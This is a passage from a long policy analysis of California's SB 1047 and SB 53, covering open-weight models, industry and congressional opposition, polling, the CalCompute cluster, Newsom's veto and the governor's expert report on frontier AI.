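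Most of these benefits come from open models in general, whereas the bill would have blocked the release of only those models above its thresholds that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Howard replied that no developer could ever show that a model was safe, since anyone could modify it, so the rule would stop every release above the threshold. That would follow if the bill had required proof of safety, but the final text required reasonable care and banned only unreasonable risk. Wiener also expected that the next generation of models would probably not have the dangerous capabilities.

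A later release suggests that developers can usefully test a model's potential for misuse before publishing its weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one on biology and cybersecurity data to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below its own threshold for high risk. The company had more money and expertise than most open-source developers, though anyone training a model for more than $100 million would have had a good deal of both.

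### Two meanings of democratizing AI

Both sides claimed to be opening AI to more people. In his open letter, Wiener presented CalCompute as help for developers and academics "priced out of the AI tech boom by large companies". To him and Economic Security California Action, democratizing AI meant having the government provide computing power. Howard wrote that many people consider openness in AI "a critical democratic principle", meaning that anyone could download, study and change a model. Mozilla compared AI to the early internet and feared that a few companies would close it off.

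A public cluster has a limited number of chips, so some organization has to decide who may use them, and the public can hold that organization to account. Anyone can easily copy released weights, so nobody has to apply for access or explain what the model is for. Open-source developers saw this lack of control over access as the main attraction, while the bill's supporters thought it would be dangerous once models became powerful enough.

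Most users of a large open model have no say in how its developer trained it, and the developer can keep the next version private. Users of a public cluster could in principle train their own model, but only if the legislature kept paying for the machines. Howard expected some of the largest future open models to come from national or academic collaborations, which would need public computing of the kind CalCompute promised. He thought the bill's safety duties would keep Stanford and the University of California out of such collaborations.

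In their letter, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI applauded CalCompute as a way to support open science and research. This was some of the warmest praise the cluster received from outside the bill's coalition, but their support for the cluster did not change their position on the rest of the bill.

### Open-weight models since 2024

Howard warned in June 2024 that restricting open models in California would make Americans more dependent on Chinese ones. He already rated two Chinese models, Qwen 2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, above Meta's Llama 3. Although Newsom vetoed the bill, Chinese developers make the best open-weight models as of December 2026. Those models are some months behind the strongest closed ones.

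SB 1047 would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the model's main training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours and would have cost about $5.6 million in chip rental, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

Meta, the best-known American publisher of open weights, has voluntarily adopted a similar rule. Under the safety framework it published in February 2025, it will not release a model that it judges to pose a high risk of catastrophic harm until it has reduced the risk. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

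Open-weight developers have much less to object to in SB 53 than in SB 1047. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no rules for derivative models and no ban on releasing a risky model. Developers above its compute threshold must publish safety information whether their weights are open or closed. Since the law took effect in January 2026, no developer appears to have publicly blamed it for a decision to withhold open weights.

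## Investors, companies and members of Congress against the bill

Investors, trade associations and most of the largest AI companies campaigned against SB 1047. In August 2024, several California Democrats in Congress also publicly opposed it.

### The investors' campaign

Two investment firms opposed the bill on behalf of startups. Y Combinator invests small sums in very young companies and coaches their founders. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had set up a website against the bill, invests much larger sums. In an August letter to Wiener, it said it had over $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 AI developers (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

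Y Combinator published an open letter against the bill in June. It argued that the bill could undermine competition, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). More than 130 startup founders signed the letter, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, worked on the campaign from Washington. After the veto, some people in Silicon Valley quietly thanked him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator's Lowe Fights for 'Little Tech' After Google Battle* (2024).

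The letter's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The claim referred to a rule, still in the June text, that a company officer must certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* also treats the jail claim as a distortion. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, compared the rule to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But the perjury rule covered the company's own sworn statements, not other people's misuse of its models.

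Andreessen Horowitz argued more convincingly that officers would have to swear to estimates, such as how large a harm a model might cause. Lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger to be legally safe, and the state would receive long documents with little useful information. The August amendments removed the threat of prosecution, but officers still had an incentive to pad the list.

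Both sides described the bill carelessly. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers must prove their models could not possibly be used for hazardous purposes. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the bill never required certainty. Wiener told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but the June text set no such condition.

### Startups and the $100 million floor

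The investors mainly argued that startups would bear the risk. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several companies it had funded had already raised more than that to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train one model, so a startup that had raised $200 million would have had to spend more than half of it on a single training run before the bill applied.

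Andreessen Horowitz misread the bill on two other points in its letter. The firm argued that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the law would have applied only to those who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune one. The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) as a sign of how many the law would soon cover. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning models that were already covered, and none of the three had reached 10^26 operations.

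The firm was right that a threshold based on a fixed number of operations becomes outdated. It cited the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern iPhone. Those controls, however, had no minimum dollar threshold like the one in SB 1047.

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "startup". Andreessen Horowitz cited an article about OpenAI's losses to show that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers. If OpenAI was a startup, the bill clearly covered startups. Wiener used the word to mean small companies, none of which was about to spend $100 million on computing for one model.

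The bill could still have harmed small companies indirectly. Many built their products on larger firms' models, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that they might suddenly lose access if a court ordered a shutdown. The August amendments removed shutdown from the listed remedies, though an injunction could still have interrupted a service.

### Would companies have left California?

Y Combinator argued that the bill would not apply to companies outside California, giving developers a "massive incentive" to move. Wiener replied that it covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, as California's 2018 privacy law did. Opponents of that law had also predicted an exodus. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the co-sponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi quotes AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who expected a modest regulatory burden to strengthen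 the region's position.

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill did not contain the test Wiener described, which was whether a developer did business in California. Since courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, the firm argued, a developer could avoid the law by moving out of state. In the same letter, the firm called the bill unconstitutional because it burdened trade between the states too heavily. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if moving to Texas were enough to escape the law, the burden on companies there would be small. The firm relied on separate opinions in a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork, in which the Court let stand a California law affecting farms mostly in other states. SB 1047 never became law, so no court ruled on the question.

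The firm's evidence that the bill would drive companies away was weak. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, long before the bill, and San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs in 2023. Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union, but Apple blamed a competition law, and Meta's dispute with European regulators was largely about using people's data for training. Both cases do show that large companies will withhold products from a rich market when they dislike its rules.

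#### The Encina study

The most quoted economic evidence came from *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a study by the consulting firm Encina Advisors dated 12 August 2024. Encina concluded that the bill would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI industries to close or leave the state. A foundation linked to the California Chamber of Commerce hosts the study, and Encina did not say who paid for it.

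Encina described how much California had to lose if AI companies moved away. The state was home to 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes considered most promising, and Bay Area startups had received $27.4 billion in 2023, over half of the world's investment in AI startups. Encina acknowledged that the loss was difficult to quantify and gave no estimate of it. It did not survey companies, estimate the cost of complying or model whether companies would move.

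The job figures cover far more than AI. Encina used the official category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding biotechnology and nanotechnology. In California that category had 111,259 workers, who earned $24.0 billion in 2023 and paid an estimated $1.86 billion in state income tax. Encina included it because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic belong to it. Those two together employed a few thousand people, and most of the other 3,496 workplaces had nothing to do with training very large models.

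The $100 million floor seemed to exclude startups. Encina's reason for thinking that the bill would still reach them came from a question-and-answer page that Andreessen Horowitz published in June, in which the firm asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data, earlier training runs and human feedback. The bill largely settled this by counting only the cost of computing, though a developer might reasonably have wondered about earlier runs.

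The reasoning about large companies was more serious. Encina cited 2023 research in which strings of text unreadable to humans made several leading chatbots ignore their safety training. A developer whose safeguards could fail this way might be unable to promise that its model posed no unreasonable risk. That is a real problem with the bill's standard, but moving to another state would not have solved it if Wiener was right about the bill's scope. Encina did not examine the scope or recommend a remedy.

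The study also contains an arithmetic error that understates Encina's own case. It reports that California's capital gains tax receipts rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase", but the increase is 132%. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* repeats the wrong figure. The Chamber published that article after the mid-August amendments had removed the new regulator and the perjury rule, but did not mention that Encina had studied the earlier version of the bill.

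### Regulating developers, and protecting the largest

Trade associations mostly argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating the technology. The eight groups that signed NetChoice's August letter called regulating the technology the bill's "fundamental problem". Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and that American technology law usually applies only once a company sells something to the public. Supporters answered that other dangerous products face checks before sale. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute compared the bill to the clinical trials that drug companies must run.

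The NetChoice signers also called the bill's critical harms theoretical, citing academic research that found language models cannot learn new skills independently. That finding addresses the fear that models will improve themselves, but it has little bearing on whether a person could use one to make a weapon, which does not require the model to learn anything by itself.

The software industry association SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association made a similar request for a veto in *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) and also warned about national security. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named TechNet, whose members included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, among the bill's opponents.

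The associations also argued that the bill would entrench the largest firms. In March, Chamber of Progress objected in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) that the bill treated models built on an existing large model more leniently than new ones, and so would discourage newcomers from training their own. Its corporate partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, so some of the companies it expected the bill to benefit were helping to fund the opposition. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" and startups do not.

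The largest companies did not act as if the bill would help them. It still could have, since a rule can cost a big company money and hurt its rivals more. But because of the bill's dollar threshold, the rivals that would have paid were other companies able to spend $100 million on a training run.

### The model developers divide

In letters to lawmakers that The Markup quoted, Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote that the bill would deter innovation and discourage the release of models like Llama.

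OpenAI came out against the bill in late August. According to Futurism, citing Bloomberg, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that AI was fueling California's economic growth. Kwon wanted the federal government to write the rules. The year before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the Senate that the federal government license advanced models. Wiener noted in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that his bill required no license and so was milder than Altman's proposal.

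In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, including by removing the Frontier Model Division, and in August he made many of the requested changes. As the bill approached its final votes, Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, adding "we are not certain of this". This is the clearest case of amendments changing a company's position, and they concerned the safety duties.

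Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training very large models and would soon have been covered by the bill, came out in favor of it on 26 August. He called the decision "a tough call" on his social network X, KQED reported. He had signed the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training larger models.

Employees often disagreed with their employers. About 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in September, according to Axios. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI earlier that year, told The Markup that the bill would have prevented a 2022 incident or led someone to report it. He alleged that Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that safety procedures required. In their letters, the companies said little about the bill's protections for employees who report such incidents.

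### Democrats in Congress

Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that nobody had yet developed reliable tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, so the state would be imposing duties that companies could not be sure how to meet. She also thought the bill neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and faked sexual images.

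Wiener answered the first point by citing draft guidance on dangerous models that the federal standards agency, NIST, had published in July. The draft was not yet an agreed test, but he argued that a state that waited for complete clarity would never act. He answered the second point by listing nine other AI bills before the legislature, which dealt with deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions.

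On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The eight members argued that developers could not fully control what users did with their products, and that trying to do so might invade users' privacy. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Khanna, who represented much of Silicon Valley, said he saw a need for legislation but feared this bill would be ineffective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both Lofgren and Khanna in its letter to the governor.

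Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, announced the next day that she opposed the bill. She wanted rules that would let small entrepreneurs and universities dominate AI instead of big technology companies. Politico suggested another motive, since Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's San Francisco seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections."

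The amendments did not satisfy Lofgren and Eshoo. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, they welcomed the new public reporting but argued that Congress should make the rules, because AI crosses state and national borders (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They did not oppose state regulation in general, and had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override. To keep people from making biological or chemical weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical materials and equipment. They also doubted that a California law could stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model online.

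Gandhi replied that Congress could override the state whenever it passed a law, and that it had failed for years to regulate privacy or social media. After the veto, Lofgren again asked for federal action (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the bill's congressional opponents to take the lead and pass the whistleblower protections they had praised (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Congress passed no comprehensive AI safety law before that session ended.

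### What the polls measured

Supporters often cited polls. Gandhi told the House Democrats that they were defying their constituents, because 77% of likely California voters supported SB 1047. Opponents had a poll with the opposite result. All of the polls were commissioned by groups with a stake in the outcome or a known position on regulation, and the results depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

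| Who commissioned the poll | Who answered | How the question described the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, linked to a sponsor of the bill | Californians | Safety tests for the most powerful AI, "reasonable safeguards", and accountability to the attorney general | 77% in favor |
| Economic Security Project, linked to a sponsor of the bill | Registered voters across the United States | Nearly the same words, with examples such as shutting down the power grid | 78% in favor |
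| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation | Californians, three times | In the third poll, safety tests, and liability for catastrophes if a company had not taken precautions | About 59% in favor in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Californians | A new state agency, and fines of "tens of millions of dollars" on small startups | 28% in favor, 46% against |

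The Chamber's wording was the furthest from the bill. The bill set fines as a share of the cost of training a covered model, so they could hardly have applied to a small startup. The Chamber also told respondents that "some say" companies would leave, without giving an opposing argument. The sponsors' questions described catastrophes and reasonable precautions but mentioned no costs. The answers to them show that most people like the idea of safety tests for powerful AI, but not that they supported this bill over its critics' objections.

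None of these questions mentioned a public computing cluster, so the polls cannot show whether voters wanted CalCompute.

### What the opponents thought of CalCompute

None of these opponents argued against CalCompute in their letters. Several praised it:

- In March the Chamber of Progress put a heading in its letter that read "CalCompute is commendable", then concluded that the bill's problems outweighed it.
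- In August the same group signed the NetChoice letter, which criticized the amendments for shrinking the plan.
- Lofgren supported "CalCompute research" in her first letter. In their joint letter, she and Eshoo supported it again but noted that its funding was unclear.
- According to Gandhi, the eight House Democrats who asked for a veto also supported it.

Andreessen Horowitz did not mention CalCompute in its 14-page letter, and neither did Encina, nor the Chamber of Commerce in its article on the study. Wiener left it out of his long reply to the two investment firms, even though he had named startups among its main users. He did cite it to Lofgren as proof that the state could promote innovation and safety together.

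Opponents could easily praise CalCompute because the bill provided no money for it. Amazon and Google, which helped to fund the Chamber of Progress, sold computing power, but they had little reason to worry about a public competitor with no funding.

Lofgren and Eshoo had the strongest reasons to value CalCompute. They counted NAIRR, the federal computing pool, among their achievements in Congress, and Eshoo had introduced a bill in 2023 to make it permanent. Their support for public computing did not weaken their opposition to the rest of SB 1047. No opponent in this group named CalCompute as a reason to accept the safety duties, and Anthropic, the one company that clearly changed its position, had asked for changes to those duties.

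## The veto and the governor's expert report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. Under the California Constitution, a bill that the governor neither signs nor returns in time becomes law, so he had to return the bill to block it. He sent the Senate a short message explaining his reasons, and on the same day he announced that three experts would help the state work out better rules.

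### Newsom's objections

Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous or more so. He argued that a law that ignored the smaller models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the rules for large models might hold back useful innovation.

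He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

Newsom disagreed with the bill's opponents on some points. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. He also thought California might have to act alone if Congress did not, whereas OpenAI and Lofgren had wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. But he wanted the rules to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a study of how its abilities and risks were developing.

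### How well the objections fit the bill

The point about smaller models has some merit. A model trained only on genetic sequences needs far less compute than a chatbot to be useful to biologists, and perhaps to someone designing a pathogen. President Biden's executive order therefore set a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for specialized models, though the legislature could have added one.

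Newsom's objection that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions was weaker. The safety duties fell on the company that trained a covered model, so a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails had none of these duties. A model's size determined whether its developer had to test it for critical harms, and whether the developer could release it depended on the results.

Supporters could therefore describe the compute threshold as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler had recommended, but only for part of the bill. The bill would have required a shutdown capability, strong security and a yearly audit for any model above the threshold, whatever its tests found. Since the Assembly committee had removed the exemption for harmless models, Newsom could fairly have complained that even a harmless model would have needed an audit every year.

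He also wrote that regulation had to adapt as the technology changed. SB 1047 would have let GovOps update the number of operations in the threshold but not replace compute with another measure.

Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argues that rules on uses cannot prevent catastrophes, because people can quickly turn a capable general model to any purpose. He also expects such rules to burden far more people than SB 1047 would have. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, also feared that burden. He pointed out that, because of one of Newsom's own executive orders, companies seeking state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

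### Would Newsom have signed a stricter bill?

Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow, and argued that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely. He thought the real reasons were some mixture of concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. He found only Ball willing to take even some of the veto message at face value. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping the market open to small companies.

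Newsom's earlier remarks support this reading. Twelve days before the veto, he told a conference in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he also said he felt a responsibility to address some of the "more extreme concerns" about AI. He did not mention small models escaping the law in either quotation.

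Lobbyists for both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities pressed Newsom's office all month, KQED reported. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have found a veto safer. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the governor's advice while there was still time to amend the bill.

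Both criticisms can be true, since a rule may miss dangerous small models and also burden harmless large ones. But fixing the first problem would have meant regulating more companies, which a governor worried about a chilling effect was unlikely to want. Mowshowitz is probably right about the fate of a stricter bill. That is evidence about Newsom's motives, but it doesn't settle whether compute is a good guide to danger.

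### Why CalCompute fell with the rest

In his veto message, Newsom named the Board of Frontier Models as one of the things the bill would create, but he did not mention CalCompute. The same day's press release, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), lists many other AI measures he had signed but does not mention CalCompute either. Neither document shows whether he liked the idea.

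The bill's backers counted CalCompute among the losses from the veto, though it was still an unfunded plan. Wiener's office said the cluster would have provided low-cost computing to researchers and startups. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) has a subheading saying that SB 1047 would have provided access to CalCompute.

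Newsom could not have approved the CalCompute plan while rejecting the safety duties. A California governor may reduce or strike out an "item of appropriation", a specific sum set aside for a purpose, and approve the rest of the bill. The governor cannot remove any other kind of provision without vetoing the whole bill.

The California Supreme Court's *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987) shows how strictly the courts limit partial vetoes. In 1984 the legislature passed a long bill to accompany the budget, and one section let poor families receive welfare payments from the day they applied. Governor George Deukmejian cut about $9.8 million from the welfare budget, signed the bill and tried to veto only that section. He argued that the section was part of the spending. The court disagreed, because the section set a rule for a department but did not set aside any money. Many laws cost money to carry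 out, and if a governor could delete any of their provisions, he would in effect be writing new laws.

CalCompute was the same kind of provision, an instruction to GovOps with no money attached, so Newsom had no sum to strike. Even a funded CalCompute would not have survived, because the item veto would have let him remove the cluster's money and sign the safety duties, but not remove the safety duties and keep the cluster.

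California also requires each bill to deal with a single subject, mainly to prevent logrolling, in which supporters of separate proposals pool their votes to pass a package of proposals that could not pass separately. In the same case, the court struck down the 1984 bill because "fiscal affairs" was too broad a subject to connect its 71 sections. SB 1047 would probably have passed this test, because the court requires only that provisions relate reasonably to each other or to a common purpose, and both halves of the bill had safe AI development as a stated aim.

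Joining two proposals in one bill can force a governor to accept one he dislikes to get one he wants, but only if he would lose something important by rejecting the bill. Newsom lost little by vetoing CalCompute, which was unfunded and which the legislature could easily pass again. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) creates the same consortium for the same purpose, without SB 1047's duties on developers. The legislature was unlikely to override the veto, since it had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

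### The working group

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, to lead the study he wanted with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes was dean of computing and data science at Berkeley. Newsom said in the veto announcement that he would work with the legislature on the subject in its next session.

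The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) does not argue for or against any particular bill. Its contributors included both opponents and supporters of SB 1047. Joseph Gonzalez, a senior adviser, had signed the letter asking for a veto, and Bengio and Lessig, who reviewed the draft, had supported the bill. The group received more than 60 public comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

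Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The group mostly reviewed existing evidence and drew lessons from history, and it made no forecast. It relied heavily on an international scientific report, led by Bengio, in which experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly or extremely fast. Bommasani and colleagues still rejected the idea that lawmakers must wait for proof of harm, noting that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

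They studied three histories at length:

- Engineers built the early internet for a small, trusted community, and its weak security proved hard to fix later. In 1988 a student's program disabled or infected 5–10% of connected machines within a day.
- Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking, while their own research confirmed the danger.
- Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming quite accurately, while the companies told the public that the science was unsettled.

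Bommasani and colleagues add shorter accounts of pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where rules saved lives without ruining an industry. One weakness of this method is that the harms of smoking and carbon emissions are now well known. A case in which experts feared a technology that proved safe would have been a harder test. Some commenters objected that AI companies are more open than tobacco companies were. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of companies may have different motives.

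The experts also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These warnings came from the large developers that SB 1047 had targeted, which somewhat supports the bill's choice of whom to regulate first.

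### Trust but verify

The group's main principle is "trust but verify". Developers know more than anyone else about their models, so the state should rely on their expertise and have them disclose what they know. But developers also have money at stake, so outsiders must be able to check what they disclose. In both the tobacco and oil cases, for example, the companies knew the truth and told the public something else.

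#### Disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues want developers to reveal more about where they get training data, how they manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release, and who uses the models. They cite a 2024 index that gave major developers average transparency scores of 31% for their measures to reduce risk and 15% for their models' effects on society.

The governor's expert group also argues that outside researchers should be able to test the models. Many companies' terms of service forbid this, and researchers who do it risk losing their accounts or being sued. The group therefore favors a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith. It considers evaluators independent only if they have no commercial ties to the developer. By that standard, the auditors that SB 1047 required companies to hire would not have been fully independent.

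#### Reports of harm

An adverse-event system collects reports of problems that occur once a product is in use, as American agencies already do for vaccines and aircraft. The group recommends starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it with experience. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and agencies with relevant expertise would see the reports. SB 1047 would have required reports only from developers, and only about incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm.

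The federal cybersecurity agency expects its own reporting system to cost billions of dollars over ten years, and many people do not comply even where reporting is mandatory. The group also suggests considering an exemption from mandatory reporting for developers who test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This seems mistaken, because the main reason to collect reports is to catch the harms that tests miss.

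#### Whistleblowers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. An AI company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so the group suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. It did not decide whether to include contractors, which it said would improve accountability but cost more. SB 1047 had protected contractors and a wider range of reports.

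### What each side got on thresholds

The group compared four ways of deciding which developers a law should cover.

| Basis of the threshold | Example | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's size | Number of employees | Generally a bad idea, because a small company can build an influential model |
| The cost of building the model | Training compute | Not on its own, but usable as a first filter |
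| The model's tested abilities | Skill at finding software flaws | Promising, though experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's effect on the world | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers of open models may not know it |

Newsom could cite the second row as support. Bommasani and colleagues write that compute is a poor guide to how people will use a model, and that better methods quickly make any fixed threshold outdated. They point to DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released four months after the veto, as evidence that developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Newer models also improve by using more compute when they answer questions, which a count of training operations does not include. The group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone after reading the public comments.

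Supporters of SB 1047 could point to the same row. The group accepted the argument that compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training, and concluded that it works best as an easy first screen for developers that may deserve closer attention. Heim and Koessler had proposed essentially the same use.

The group preferred the European approach over a single fixed threshold. EU regulators apply a compute threshold but can also consider a model's abilities, its number of users and other measures, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. This addresses Newsom's concern about small models while keeping the compute threshold. SB 1047 had no equivalent. The group's account of the bill is incomplete, though, because it mentions the $100 million threshold but not the 10^26 operations.

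The group did not recommend SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models or its shutdown requirement. Newsom welcomed the report as a basis for "workable guardrails" (California Governor's Office, 2025), and his office later said that SB 53 "builds on" its recommendations. In November 2026 his administration went well beyond those recommendations.

### Public computing, left out again

Bommasani and colleagues made no recommendation about public computing. They mention it only near the end of their report, in a summary of comments on topics they considered outside their task. Several commenters had asked for public money for AI research, citing researchers' lack of compute and New York's Empire AI. Newsom had not asked the group about a computing cluster, and the group had read his request as a question about governing the most advanced models.

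The omission is surprising because Li had campaigned for public research computing for years. It also leaves a gap in the plan to verify what companies disclose. The group wanted thousands of independent people to test AI models and addressed the legal obstacles they face, but it did not discuss where a university researcher with four chips would find the computing power to test a large open-weight model.

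## SB 53: disclosure duties and a cluster still to be planned

The governor's expert group left out public computing, but Wiener had already revived CalCompute in SB 53. In March 2025 the bill contained only the plan for the cluster and protections for whistleblowers. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 before the group published its final report in June, and the safety duties were added later.

### How the bill grew and shrank

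The March version of SB 53 barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who warned of a "critical risk", meaning a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on the computing for one model. SB 1047 had used the same cost threshold but also required a minimum number of computing operations. The March version required no safety plans, tests or incident reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition in time for its April hearing. Supporters included Oakland Privacy, which in 2024 had wanted SB 1047 amended before it would support it.

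Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53.

On 8 July, three weeks after the expert group's final report, Wiener added duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a safety plan, publish a report with each new model and tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days. A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed limiting the duties to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, to spare small startups, and requiring yearly outside audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model. The committee pointed out that, unlike SB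 1047, the bill did not require them to be able to.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, and the Chamber of Progress now opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations said they would oppose it too unless Wiener amended it.

He amended it again on 5 September. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis for a second hearing that month, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were:

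- The audits disappeared.
- The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Several kinds of incident counted only if they caused harm.

The attorney general also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature. One change made the bill slightly stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

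Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Who is covered

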